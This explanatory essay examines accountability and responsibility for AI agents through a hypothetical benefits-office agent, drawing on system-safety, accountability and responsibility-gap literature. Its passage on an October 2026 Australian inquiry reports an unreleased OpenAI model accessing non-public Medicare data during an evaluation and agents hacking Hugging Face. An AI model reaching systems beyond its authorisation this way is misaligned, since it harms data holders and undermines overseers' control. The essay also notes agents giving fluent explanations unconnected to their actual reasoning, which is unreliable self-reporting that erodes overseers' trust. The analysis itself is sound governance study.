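The interviews support some dimensions better than others. Performative behaviour hardly came up at the banks, and most of the civil society representatives had never seen an example of dynamic change. Dobbe and Wolters also started their analysis with the eight dimensions as categories, which made it easier to find examples of them than to discover errors in the list. Both banks were Dutch, and the firms whose practices the researchers mapped all relied on one outside company. Wolters was affiliated with Deeploy,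 a Utrecht company that the two researchers thank in a published correction for research opportunities and internship supervision. The fieldwork took place in late 2021 and early 2022, before the rise of generative AI. The study is therefore better evidence that these problems occur than of how common they are, especially in AI agents.

Dobbe and Wolters derive ten guidelines from the work:

1. Form a multidisciplinary team at the start.
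2. Have that team define the system's boundaries.
3. Make it possible to identify and reduce vulnerabilities while specifying the system.
4. Write a first specification of the whole system before experimenting with models.
5. Create feedback channels for the different people involved.
6. Decide how to monitor and evaluate the system in use.
7. Verify and validate the whole system before putting it into operation.
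8. Be open about its development, design, use and governance.
9. Build knowledge and communication among the people involved.
10. Establish a safe culture and adequate management.

Bank A had broken the first guideline by bringing in its analysts only when the model was ready to test, even though most of the guidelines sound like ordinary good management. One of its engineers said that with a badly designed decision process, "a very good model can lead to terrible outcomes". Dobbe and Wolters have not tested whether the guidelines help. They also excluded the conditions for effective outside oversight from their study, so it covers the middle of the control structure much better than the top.

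### General-purpose models and agents

In February 2025, Dobbe applied the argument to general-purpose AI in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, a response to the International AI Safety Report, to which 96 experts had contributed. Dobbe objects that the experts mostly treat safety as the reliability of a model's outputs. An accurate facial recognition system can reliably help a malicious government to marginalise people. Weather predictions are often wrong, but aviation copes because pilots get fresh measurements and train for sudden changes.

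Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron. He argues partly that no model can be safe in isolation, but this is also true of narrow models, so it doesn't show that general ones are worse. The rest of his argument depends on what Leveson calls the *curse of flexibility*. Software isn't limited by physical materials, as a bridge is, so it can grow until nobody understands what it should do. Dobbe considers generative AI the extreme case, because even its developers can't explain much of how it works internally, and because the people who build a model are far removed from those who know where it will be used. For many safety-critical purposes, he would prefer simpler models or no AI at all.

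This is a good reason for caution, but the weather example weakens the stronger conclusion. If pilots can fly safely with unreliable forecasts, a benefits office might safely use an unpredictable model that can only flag claims for a caseworker. Dobbe partly allows for this, since he suggests looking for acceptable ways to work with unsafe outputs before reconsidering the model. The case against a general-purpose model is stronger when it runs an agent that can stop payments itself, because fewer people can catch a bad output before it affects a household.

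System safety can describe such an agent with little change. In Dobbe's 2022 chapter, an AI system can be a controller that steers its own process. The benefits agent controls payments and the caseworkers control the agent, so the caseworkers need to understand both how benefits work and how the agent behaves. To keep that understanding current, Dobbe wants designers, operators and affected people to compare and update their *mental models*, their working ideas of how the system behaves.

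### Whether anyone is to blame

Leveson's seventh lesson is that "blame is the enemy of safety". People who expect punishment hide their mistakes. Suppose a caseworker realises she has been confirming the agent's stops without reading them. If she is too afraid to report this for two working days, another 128 households wrongly lose their payments.

But suppose a manager at the vendor knew that the update had failed its tests and released it anyway to earn a bonus. We can see from the control structure that nobody stopped him because the office had no power to refuse the update, but we can't see how much blame he deserves. A company might even welcome this kind of explanation, because it could attribute the failure to the whole system and avoid blaming anyone in particular. Dobbe approaches accountability and responsibility through safety, whereas Virginia Dignum starts from them. The 64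 households may want someone held responsible as well as a better control structure.

In the 2022 chapter, Dobbe writes that people sometimes mistake system safety for a way to shift accountability from humans to the system, when it has helped to structure individual responsibility. A control structure assigns duties in advance. If the vendor had put the manager in charge of testing updates, the manager couldn't excuse himself by blaming the system. Dobbe's 2025 response adds that once developers and deployers can foresee a malfunction, they are responsible for preventing it. Leaving that to lay users would make them a *moral crumple zone*, a term for people who take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent.

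Dobbe draws on *Just Culture*, by the safety researcher and pilot Sidney Dekker, for how to judge people after an accident. An organisation decides beforehand how it will judge risky conduct, keeps this process separate from performance reviews and allows appeals. People who know the work take part, and staff have a say in who judges. Under this process the caseworker could report her mistake and expect a fair hearing, while the manager could still face consequences.

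Investigators can look at individuals and organisations together. In 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a pedestrian while the test driver was looking at her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board identified the driver's distraction as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its drivers and too little protection against their complacency, and it traced these failures to an inadequate safety culture.

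The reply works better for duties than for blame. A control structure can show that the manager broke his duty to test the update, but not whether pressure from his own boss partly excuses him, or whether an engineer who suspected the fault and kept quiet shares the blame. Dekker's procedure settles who decides such questions but gives them no standard for deciding. It is also a procedure for an organisation to judge its own staff, whereas the benefits failure involves four organisations, and the households belong to none of them. The households could take part when the office designs its safeguards, as Dobbe wants, and still have no way to make the vendor explain its actions to them afterwards.

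## Accountability: who must answer, to whom, and with what consequence

The 64 households want to know why their payments stopped. Accountability to them requires someone who can question the organisations involved and act on the answers. A notice on the office's website, a statement from the vendor and an apology from the contractor would not be enough, even together.

### A relationship with seven parts

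People often call an organisation accountable when they just mean that it behaves well. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), compares the word to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposes a narrower meaning. Bovens, a professor of public administration at Utrecht University, lists seven elements:

1. a relationship between an actor and a forum
2. an obligation on the actor's side
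3. an explanation and a justification
4. the actor's own conduct as their subject
5. the forum's ability to ask questions
6. its ability to judge what it hears
7. possible consequences for the actor

Both the actor and the forum can be a person or an organisation. The forum might be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. The obligation may be informal, as with press conferences, or self-imposed, as with a voluntary audit.

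The list excludes much of what organisations present as accountability. A notice on the office's website does not qualify because it is not addressed to a particular forum. Consulting claimants before the update would be participation, since accountability concerns what an actor has already done. Rolling back the update would be control, because the contractor can do it without explaining anything to anyone, and Bovens considers control the wider category. Accountability can still influence conduct in advance, as a vendor that expects questions about its tests has a reason to run them.

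Scholars disagree about whether consequences belong in the definition of accountability. Bovens includes them because an actor that risks nothing is only passing on information. The possibility of consequences is enough, and they don't have to be punishments. Many ombudsmen cannot impose fines but are good at getting people redress. The consequences may also come from someone other than the forum, as when auditors expose waste and parliament then puts pressure on the minister.

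In *Two Concepts of Accountability* (2010), Bovens distinguishes accountability as a *mechanism*, the relationship described above, from accountability as a *virtue*, a willingness to act transparently, fairly and responsively. If the vendor's founder answers every email from a claimant although nobody can make her, she has the virtue without the mechanism. If she is evasive but has to testify before an inspector, the mechanism is there without the virtue. A lack of virtue shows up as bad conduct, and a faulty mechanism as a gap in oversight.

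The households need the mechanism more, because they can't take their claims to a vendor that behaves better. But more of it isn't always better. Bovens describes an "accountability trap", in which officials under frequent scrutiny get better at satisfying their forums without necessarily providing a better service. If the office had to report how many of its decisions the appeals panel overturned, it could improve the figure by making appeals harder to file.

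### Answerability in the benefits office

*Accountability in Artificial Intelligence* (Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi, 2023) applies a similar idea to AI. It defines accountability as answerability and gives three conditions that make it possible: recognition of authority, interrogation and limitation of power.

The first two fail easily in the benefits office. The vendor may not recognise the households' authority to question it, because it regards them as the office's customers. Interrogation fails if the appeals panel can read the letter that stopped a payment but can't question the engineers who wrote the update. Limitation of power fails if the office depends so heavily on the vendor that the vendor can safely ignore the office's questions.

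Novelli and colleagues then describe any accountability relationship by seven features: context, range, agent, forum, standards, process and implications. "Agent" here means the party that answers, not an AI agent. The benefits office has at least two such relationships.

| Feature | The office answers to the appeals panel | The vendor answers to the office |
|---|---|---|
| Context | a public service to which people have a legal right | a commercial contract |
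| Range | decisions on individual claims | speed and uptime |
| Agent | the head of the office | the vendor |
| Forum | the appeals panel | the head of the office |
| Standards | benefits law | the terms of the contract |
| Process | a hearing, with documents and questions | a monthly performance report |
| Implications | the panel restores the payment | the vendor loses part of its fee |

Both columns are complete, but nobody has to explain the update. The panel judges one claim at a time, and the office asks only about speed and uptime, so the vendor could report excellent results for the month. Even if the office widened the contract to cover errors and testing, there would still be no column in which the vendor answers to the households.

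Novelli and colleagues also distinguish four goals. *Compliance* means getting the agent to follow legal and ethical standards. *Report* means recording the agent's conduct so that the agent can explain it. *Oversight* means examining the record and gathering evidence, and *enforcement* means deciding the consequences. These goals often support one another, but policymakers may stress some over others, depending on whether they want to prevent failures or respond to them. Under a law that stressed only reporting, the benefits office could keep complete records that nobody examines.

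### Other definitions

These are two of many definitions. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review of 217 articles on the accountability of non-governmental organisations that found 113 different conceptions of it.

Some of the disagreement comes from using one word for two kinds of relationship. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, borrows the distinction from the philosopher Jeremy Waldron. In *agent accountability*, someone who has delegated a task checks how the other party performed it. In *forensic accountability*, people trace a harm to its source and demand a justification under general legal or moral standards, whether or not they had an agreement with whoever caused it. Lechterman's example is the World Bank, which answers closely to the governments that authorise it and hardly at all to the people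 its decisions affect, so its defenders and critics can both be right. The benefits vendor likewise answers to the office that hired it and not to the households.

Lechterman argues that accountability mainly serves to check compliance with standards, so it can't settle what the standards should be. Officials who faithfully carry out a genocidal regime's orders are highly accountable to their superiors. The appeals panel can check whether the office applied its three-night rule for live-in partners, but not whether three is the right number. Lechterman still thinks accounts are worth demanding before people agree on standards, because they may reveal problems that help people agree. If dozens of claimants whose partners work night shifts lose their benefits, that is useful evidence about the rule.

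AI researcher Joanna Bryson, in *The Limits of Artificial Agency*, defines accountability as a society's capacity to trace responsibility. A case can meet either her definition or Bovens's without meeting the other. If investigators traced the faulty update to one manager at the vendor, whom no forum had the power to question, responsibility would be traceable, but there would not yet be accountability in Bovens's sense. Conversely, a court might hold the vendor to account as a company without finding out which employee was at fault. The definitions differ less in practice, because Bryson also wants societies to build systems that hold powerful organisations to account. Virginia Dignum's definition, which centres on explaining and justifying decisions to the people a system interacts with, leaves out consequences.

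Bovens's definition is the most useful for the benefits office because it shows which part of accountability is missing. If the vendor publishes a frank report but then refuses to take questions, the households know to ask parliament to make the vendor answer them.

### Transparency and legal liability

Organisations under pressure often offer transparency instead of accountability. Bovens considers open information a prerequisite for accountability but not enough on its own, because a forum may never scrutinise it. Bryson sees transparency as the way to implement accountability, with no value as an end in itself.

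Information may also be useless to the people who receive it. Lechterman mentions that when Reddit published the code for its content moderation, prominent computer scientists disagreed on how to interpret it. A household with no rent money would learn even less from the update's source code. Publishing the agent's full records would also expose other claimants' private lives.

Jonathan Fox, whose work Cranefield and Oren summarise, describes steps between transparency and accountability. An institution that only releases existing information has "opaque" transparency. If people can also demand explanations, they get new information and a soft form of accountability. Hard accountability also requires the capacity to punish or compensate. The appeals panel has that capacity for single payments, but the public has only the information the office chooses to release.

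Legal liability, the obligation under the law to pay compensation or bear a penalty, can also exist without accountability. The vendor's insurer might compensate all 64 households without anyone explaining what happened, on condition that everyone stops asking questions. Conversely, in an example from Cranefield and Oren, a contractor that followed every safety regulation may have no case to answer after an accident, but a tribunal that has heard its account can still recommend new procedures.

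Many families in arrears would rather have compensation than an explanation. But a settlement gives the vendor no reason to disclose what went wrong to the next city that buys its agent.

### Nissenbaum's four barriers

Computers make it easier to avoid being held accountable. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four reasons for this in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her examples was the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. The software had errors, but the design, the testing and the manufacturer's response to early complaints were also at fault, and different people had worked on each.

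When many people contribute to an outcome, it becomes hard to say who should answer for it. This is the problem of *many hands*, and it applies to the four organisations behind the benefits agent.

*Bugs* are a barrier because everyone expects software to contain some errors. If the vendor can pass off the faulty update as a normal bug, people stop asking whether proper tests would have caught it. The third barrier is the *computer as scapegoat*. A caseworker may truthfully tell a claimant that the system stopped her payment, and the conversation usually ends there. The last barrier is *ownership without liability*, where a company claims the rights to its software but disclaims responsibility for what the software does. The vendor's licence might forbid the office to inspect the agent and also exclude any warranty that it works.

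In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), Nissenbaum, A. Feder Cooper, Emanuel Moss and Benjamin Laufer argue that machine learning has made these barriers harder to overcome. Developers now assemble systems from datasets, models and tools made by other organisations, so more people have a hand in each one. Bugs have become harder to define, because a model that works as intended still makes some mistakes. An error rate of 4% could be a fault in the update or the performance that the vendor promised. How a model works is also hard to explain, so a company can blame the algorithm more convincingly than it could blame an ordinary program.

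The 2022 paper combines Nissenbaum's original approach, which started from moral blame, with the kind of relationship that Bovens describes. This is sensible because dividing moral blame among four organisations would take a long time, and a forum can begin by asking each of them what it did.

Bovens describes four ways for a forum to deal with the problem of many hands. It can treat the whole organisation as the actor, which avoids sorting out who did what inside it. It can start with the person at the top, who answers for everyone below. It can pick any member to answer for all, which is quick but unfair to a junior clerk in a large organisation. Or it can judge individuals by what each contributed, which is fairest but needs the most evidence.

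All four assume that the contributors belong to one organisation. The head of the benefits office can't answer for the vendor's engineers as a minister answers for civil servants, because the engineers don't work for her. A parliamentary inquiry could summon all four organisations, but it would need records that show how their contributions fitted together. According to Lechterman, better record-keeping would solve some cases, although a chain of contributions can be so long and tangled that nobody can separate them in practice.

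Another approach comes from Nissenbaum, who, as Lechterman explains, holds that someone can be accountable for a harm without being responsible for it, as a dog's owner is when the dog bites someone. A law could therefore require the office to answer for the agent, whoever caused the fault. The households would then at least know where to go. This works well only if the office can get answers from the vendor. Otherwise, the law makes the office answer for the agent without the knowledge or control it needs to do so.

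### OpenAI before an Australian committee

In October 2026 OpenAI had to explain an agent's conduct to an Australian inquiry, a forum with which it had no contract. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, an unreleased OpenAI model accessed non-public statistics from Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, on 18 June. OpenAI said this happened during an evaluation and that the model saw no personal health records. The company discovered the breach in August, when it reviewed its training incidents after its agents had hacked the technology firm Hugging Face. It told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing a publicly available address.

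The email arrived 84 days after the breach. OpenAI didn't know about the breach for much of that time, so the delay it had to justify was shorter, between 10 and 40 days depending on when in August it found out.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breaches public in late September. On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared in Sydney before a parliamentary inquiry into AI and began with an apology.

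Most of Bovens's elements are easy to find. OpenAI was the actor, and the forum was a committee of 12 members of parliament and senators from Labor, the Liberals and the independents, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. When the committee asked why OpenAI had not contacted ministers immediately, Kwon explained that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical counterparts. He admitted that this was "not good enough". He gave an account in the full sense, because he answered a question with a reason and conceded that the reason didn't justify the conduct.

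The obligation was weaker. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had been trying to find a standard for its "voluntary actions", and he supported a framework for mandatory disclosure because it would set clear expectations. A forum that follows Bovens's second strategy starts at the top of an organisation, but Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, declined to appear, and the company chose who would answer for it.

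OpenAI also had a large influence on when the process began, because the committee couldn't ask about the breach until it knew of it. Much of what the committee then heard, including the assurance about health records, came from OpenAI's own investigation. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" and found no similar breaches of Australian government sites. The committee can question these statements, but it can't verify them unless it or someone it trusts can examine the underlying records.

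Albanese, who was not on the committee, had already said he was deeply disappointed by the delay. By 6 October the consequences for OpenAI were bad publicity, a government taskforce to investigate the breaches, and the prospect of new regulation. Bovens would count the publicity as a consequence, and even having to explain oneself in front of cameras, though the publicity may not matter much to a company of OpenAI's size. A fine would be easier to measure, but a legal duty to report breaches might do more, because it would create the obligation that was missing in August.

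The process did produce some learning, which Bovens gives as one purpose of accountability. Kwon said that OpenAI would now notify affected parties at once, even with partial information, and that it was checking its agents' tests back to November 2025. It had also begun to monitor models in real time during training tests, with an alarm for unauthorised contact with the internet. He said that OpenAI had recently alerted the state government of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. This was much faster than in the Medicare case, but OpenAI had not yet solved the underlying problem.

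The hearings were due to continue until 9 October. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts show delays and worries in Canberra. If officials were slow to act on the email of 10 September, they also owe parliament an account, which OpenAI's apology does not replace.

### Whether an agent can give an account

Kwon answered for the model, but an agent can produce its own explanations. Cranefield and Oren ask what it would take for software agents to take part in accountability, by giving accounts and by demanding them from others.

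In a hypothetical example, robots are working after an earthquake. A supply robot arrives hours late, and injured people get much worse. Its human operator asks why. The robot says that it gave way to a rescue robot and then met an obstacle that wasn't on its map. The operator asks why it didn't request a new map. The robot replies that its rules allowed a request only if the map was at least a day old, and this one was two hours old. The operator lowers the limit to one hour and orders the mapping drones to fly more often, postponing their maintenance checks. A few days later, several drones stop working. The operator's supervisor investigates and finds that the operator never asked a maintenance technician about the change.

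The robots' accounts are useful because they lead people to a rule they can fix and, later, to a person who made a careless decision. However, the scenario is fictional and simplifies the problem. The supply robot follows explicit rules, so it can cite the one that determined its choice. An agent built on a language model can stop a payment and give a fluent reason that has little to do with how the model reached the decision.

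Cranefield and Oren present a research agenda that leaves several such difficulties open. An agent has to select what to record before anyone has asked a question. The benefits agent makes 1,600 decisions in an eight-hour day. A complete record would overwhelm a caseworker, but a short summary might leave out the detail that matters. Somebody must also decide when an inquiry is worthwhile. Each inquiry may add a rule, and Cranefield and Oren warn that agents that demand accounts could build up layers of bureaucracy, much as universities do.

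Even a truthful explanation would not be enough to make the benefits agent answerable. The agent could meet some of Bovens's conditions, since it can describe its conduct and respond to questions, but the condition that it face consequences is harder to meet. According to Lechterman, Luciano Floridi and J.W. Sanders argue that AI can be accountable without being responsible, because people can sanction it by modifying or deleting it. Cranefield and Oren similarly expect a rational agent to put more effort into tasks for which it might face sanctions.

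That may work for an agent whose designers have given it a goal of avoiding sanctions. Deleting the benefits agent is more like a repair than a sanction. It protects the next claimants, but the prospect of deletion gives the agent no reason to behave differently, and the vendor can install another copy the next morning. Bryson makes a related distinction between parties that are unique and vulnerable, such as most people and many companies, and those that are not. She puts intelligent legal systems in the same category as shell companies because they may be able to know and carry out the law but have little to lose. If the vendor could send the agent to the hearing in its place, the vendor could meet its duty to answer while risking very little.

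An agent's account is better understood as evidence. The benefits agent's records might show that it began to misread one field on the claim form at 9.04 on the morning of the update, and the appeals panel should see them. But the agent can't explain why the vendor released the update without testing it on old claims. It also has no authority to promise that the vendor will test the next one, and no money to pay the households. The panel needs someone from the vendor who can do all three.

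## Responsibility: duties beforehand and blame afterwards

The person who answers the appeals panel's questions may have done nothing wrong. The vendor could send a director who joined a week after the company released a faulty update. She could explain why the company released it, promise better tests and pay the households. To find out who deserves blame, the panel would have to ask who had a duty to prevent the failure, and what those people knew and could have done at the time.

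### Four senses of "responsibility"

In *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart used a story about a sea captain to distinguish four senses of "responsibility". The captain was responsible for the safety of everyone on board. Hart calls this *role responsibility*, meaning the duties that come with a position. The captain got drunk every night, and the ship sank. He claimed that winter storms were responsible, which is *causal responsibility*, and events can have it as well as people. Doctors considered him responsible for his actions, despite rumours that he was insane. This is *capacity responsibility*, the ability to understand and control one's actions. A court found him criminally responsible for his negligence. Hart calls this *liability responsibility*, because the captain met the conditions for punishment. The moral equivalent is meeting the conditions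 for blame.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, complain that debates about AI rarely reflect the different senses of responsibility. The differences matter because some senses concern future actions and others past ones.

| Hart's sense | In the benefits office | Direction in time |
|---|---|---|
| Role | The vendor's test manager has to check each update before release. | Forward: a duty to prevent harm |
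| Causal | The update led to the wrongly stopped payments. | Backward, but without implying blame |
| Liability | The test manager deserves blame, or the vendor owes compensation. | Backward |
| Capacity | The test manager can understand the results and act on them. | Both, since duties and blame are unfair without it |

A person can have a duty without deserving blame, and vice versa. A test manager who starts work the day after a faulty release must check the next update but is not to blame for the faulty one. Her predecessor may deserve all the blame, even though he has left the job and no longer has any duties to claimants.

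Duties and blame can also fall on different parties. In *Different Forms of Responsibility in Multiagent Systems*, Yazdanpanah, Gerding and colleagues (2021) imagine two self-driving cars approaching a crossing. Neither can guarantee that both get across safely, because each depends on what the other does, but together they can guarantee it by taking turns. If they crash, either car could have prevented it by stopping. The pair is therefore responsible for a safe crossing, while each car is responsible for a crash. Yazdanpanah and colleagues define responsibility here by what an agent can bring about or avoid, whether or not it has a duty, so they can apply the word to cars. The same pattern occurs among people. The vendor can't ensure a safe update alone if the contractor might install it badly, but either of them could have kept the faulty update out of the benefits office.

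### When someone deserves blame

*Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* (Porter, 2021) sets out four conditions for moral responsibility: the capacities of a moral agent, some causal contribution to the harm, control and knowledge. Blame also requires wrongdoing. Assuming the adults in the benefits case have the necessary capacities, we still need to check causal contribution, knowledge, control and wrongdoing.

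The manager who released the update for his bonus, knowing that it had failed its tests, meets all the conditions for blame. The contractor's engineer who installed it contributed to the harm and controlled the installation, but he didn't know about the tests. A caseworker who sees payments stop but has no permission to pause the agent has knowledge without control. If the head of the office shuts the agent down, she knowingly and freely delays correct decisions too, but she does nothing wrong because she is preventing something worse.

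Ignorance excuses people only if they are not at fault for being ignorant. The engineer's excuse would be much weaker if the report of the failed test had come with the update and he hadn't opened it.

People can deserve blame even when they couldn't have found out what would happen. In Yazdanpanah and colleagues' formal analysis of the crossing, neither car can tell which of two situations it is in. The researchers still count both cars as blameworthy, because stopping would have avoided the crash in either situation. Similarly, an office that can't predict what an update will do may still know that it could keep the old version for another week.

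### Matthias's responsibility gap

The best-known argument that AI can leave nobody to blame comes from Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004). Matthias explains that the operator of an ordinary machine is responsible for what happens if the machine works as its manual specifies, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. If someone burns down his house with a candle, we blame him, but if the candle explodes, we blame the company that made it.

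Now take one of Matthias's own examples, a robotic toy dog that can improve its way of walking. It discovers that galloping saves its battery, and while galloping around the flat it injures a small child. The manufacturer didn't program it to gallop, and the parents didn't tell it to. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. We can justly hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.
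2. Some machines change their own rules while they operate, so their makers and operators can't predict or control everything they do.
3. Therefore, nobody has enough control over some of the harm to be responsible for it.
4. Society won't give up these machines, because simpler ones can't do the same work.
5. Therefore, society faces a growing responsibility gap.

It is hard to deny that responsibility requires control, but the control may come earlier than the harm. Hart's captain may have been too drunk to steer when the ship sank, but that would not excuse him, because he chose to drink. Porter applies this idea, which philosophers call *tracing*, to people who delegate tasks to machines. In one of her hypothetical cases, a care-home robot helps elderly residents stand up and adapts to their preferences. When a resident called Tom expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower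 is running outside, the robot wrenches his shoulders. Nobody foresaw this, but Porter argues that the harm is still attributable to the people who delegated the lifting, including those who deployed the robot in the home and those who designed and approved it for that purpose.

"Attributable" means that we have grounds to judge these people morally, though we may judge in their favour. Porter thinks they deserve blame if they were negligent or if the purpose of using the robot didn't justify the risk. Under this standard, a benefits office that introduced an agent to get money to families in hours instead of weeks would have a better defence than one that only wanted to cut its wage bill, even if both had tested the agent equally well.

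Nobody can predict a learning machine's individual mistakes, but people who impose a risk on others often know its approximate size. If the head of the office knows the agent's error rate, she can't say which households will lose their money in the next hour, but she knows there will be about eight. Matthias rejects this kind of argument in a footnote. He writes that even if 97% of lifts run close to their best performance, this is no guarantee against errors and so doesn't help to answer the question of responsibility. He is right that the percentage doesn't show who caused a particular error, but we need it to judge whether someone should have exposed the public to that many errors.

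The premise also fits today's agents less well than it fits the dog, because their models usually stay fixed until people update them. However, Matthias had a second reason for doubting control, which still largely applies to an agent that has stopped learning. People can't read what a neural network has learned, so they have to infer it by testing the network and observing its output.

The third step generalises too quickly from makers and operators to everybody, since regulators, managers and buyers also make decisions about machines. Matthias concedes that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without warning people of the dangers. He treats that as a separate issue and adds that there may have been no safer lift to sell. But the manufacturer's responsibility for the sale may be what matters to someone who has been harmed.

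Matthias supports the fourth step by saying that most citizens wouldn't accept leaving tasks such as traffic control and automated diagnosis undone. He offers no evidence for this. It is plausible for a hospital with no pathologist, but less so for benefits claims, which caseworkers can decide more slowly. He also includes cases in which human supervision is impossible "for economic reasons", but when an office finds supervision too expensive, someone has decided that it isn't worth the money.

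A smaller class of cases remains. Suppose the tax agency announces a minor change to the format of its records. The vendor tests the benefits agent on thousands of these records, the office checks a sample, and neither finds a problem. The agent then misreads one rare combination of entries and stops payments to everyone whose records contain it. The people involved made reasonable choices at every stage.

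### Whether there is a gap, and whether it matters

In *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, Friedman sorts the replies to this problem by whether people think responsibility gaps exist and, if so, whether they find them concerning.

*Responsibility Gaps* defines a responsibility gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility the leading theories let us attribute to people and our strong intuitions about how much somebody should bear. The misread tax records leave a gap only if they produce such a mismatch. A flood that destroys the contractor's servers doesn't, because we don't expect anyone to take the blame for the weather.

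This makes responsibility gaps harder to find than they first appear. The more careful everyone was, the more the case looks like bad luck, and the less we feel that somebody must be to blame. The philosopher Peter Königs asks people who believe in these gaps to explain exactly when they arise and why we should worry about them. *The risks of autonomous machines* goes further and denies that they exist. It argues that either nobody is to blame for the harm, or designers, manufacturers, regulators and others like them are indirectly to blame. On this view, we should worry about machines that expose people to more risk than is morally acceptable.

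The best answer to these sceptics is that an agent's mistake doesn't feel like a flood to the person it harms. The agent read her file, took account of what was in it and refused to pay her. She would be right to resent a caseworker who did that without a good reason. The agent's decision has the same form and effect, but there may be nobody for her to resent. The sceptics can reply that feelings are a poor guide, since people also get angry with printers. *Responsibility gaps and technology* treats how much weight to give such reactions as a central unsettled issue, and concludes that the problem lies in how we think about responsibility, not in advanced technology.

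Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give several reasons why responsibility gaps matter. People who can always find a legitimate excuse have less incentive to be careful, and victims are less likely to get compensation. People who can't direct their resentment at a suitable target may give up on the idea of putting wrongs right. They may also look for a scapegoat, a danger the philosopher John Danaher has pointed out.

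Only some of these worries depend on blame. A public fund could compensate the households without finding anyone at fault, and inspections could give the vendor a reason to be careful. Königs therefore thinks we needn't worry too much about responsibility gaps when they do occur. The worry about resentment is harder to answer this way, because a payment from a fund doesn't establish that anybody wronged the family, and in the case of the tax records perhaps nobody did.

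Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, whose 2016 argument Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, compare AI with bridges. When a bridge collapses although its builders took every reasonable precaution, we accept that nobody is to blame. Simpson and Müller argue that we could accept the same of AI, provided that it reduces the overall risk, keeps the risk to each person to a minimum, and fails as rarely as technology allows. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in blame are acceptable, but they think this argument comes close to assuming its conclusion. We know from long experience what care bridge-builders owe the public, but people disagree about what care is owed with AI. And if engineers alone decide what level of safety is enough, they may conclude in good faith that nobody is ever at fault. Courts have faced this problem in medicine, and have become less willing to leave the standard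 of care entirely to doctors.

Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, rejects the assumption that technology creates a special responsibility gap, because moral responsibility is a dynamic and flexible process that can include new kinds of entity. History gives this some support, since people also had to work out how to divide responsibility between candle-makers and their customers. But flexible practices can also lead people to blame the wrong person. An office might get used to blaming whichever caseworker last clicked "confirm", even though that caseworker was the person least able to prevent the harm.

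People who knowingly release an unpredictable machine are better candidates for blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that a military commander who deploys a system he knows to be unpredictable can be culpable if it unlawfully kills civilians. They judge a road safety official who knowingly allows an unpredictable car onto public roads the same way. They are less sure about blaming developers, who usually have less say in how managers use their work. This answers most of the cases that worried Matthias, but not the tax records case, because everyone there had good reason to believe the agent was reliable.

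### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci identify four responsibility gaps, only one of which concerns blame. They stress that systems that don't learn can also produce these gaps. Because they count accountability as part of responsibility, two of the four gaps concern explanations that people owe to others.

In a *culpability gap*, the kind of gap Matthias described, harm occurs and everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. The misread tax records are an example, at least for anyone who thinks somebody should be blamed.

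A *moral accountability gap* opens when people can no longer explain their decisions to one another as friends and colleagues ordinarily do. Suppose a caseworker confirms an agent's recommendation to stop a payment. When the claimant, whom she has known for years, asks her why, she can only reply that the agent recommended it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the similar example of a doctor who can't tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis because an AI system produced it.

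A *public accountability gap* affects people who hold public office. When a parliamentary committee asks the head of the benefits office how the agent weighs a claimant's savings, she has to refer the question to the vendor, which treats the answer as a trade secret. Caseworkers used to have wide discretion over individual claims, and citizens could at least meet them. Much of that discretion has moved to programmers and data analysts, often in private companies, who never appear before the public. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality* (2018), in which contractors for several US states couldn't or wouldn't explain why the states' welfare systems had made mistakes.

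The *active responsibility gap* concerns duties rather than blame. A product manager at the vendor may believe that faster decisions help claimants and that wrongly stopped payments are the appeals panel's business, so she doesn't recognise her obligation to prevent them. A caseworker may recognise her obligation but fail to meet it because nobody has trained her to question the agent and her supervisor complains whenever she slows it down.

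These gaps need different remedies. Software that explains the agent's reasoning might help the caseworker answer her acquaintance, but it won't make the product manager see claimants as her concern. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that explainable AI is neither sufficient nor always necessary. An explanation may come too late to prevent anything, and we don't need one to blame an official who approved a car whose behaviour he knew nobody could predict. They are equally doubtful about relying on new compensation rules alone, since a rich company may find it easier to pay than to change.

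### Meaningful human control and moral entanglement

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would address all four gaps by designing systems for *meaningful human control*, a term from the debate about autonomous weapons. They use a version that Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven developed in 2018, which has two conditions.

The first is *tracking*, which requires the whole sociotechnical system to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts. Benefits law exists so that entitled households have enough to live on. If complaints pile up and the agent and the office keep stopping payments to meet an hourly target, the system is tracking the target instead of the law's purpose. The agent itself doesn't have to understand that purpose, because caseworkers who notice the complaints and restore the payments can make the whole system responsive.

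The second condition is *tracing*. For each relevant action of the system, at least one person involved in its design, development or use must understand what the system can and can't do. The same person must also realise that others may rightly hold her responsible for its behaviour, and be able to live up to that role. In the benefits office, the vendor's engineer and the caseworker may together have everything that tracing requires, though neither satisfies it alone. The engineer may understand the agent's weaknesses but consider the households somebody else's problem, while the caseworker cares about the households but doesn't understand the agent.

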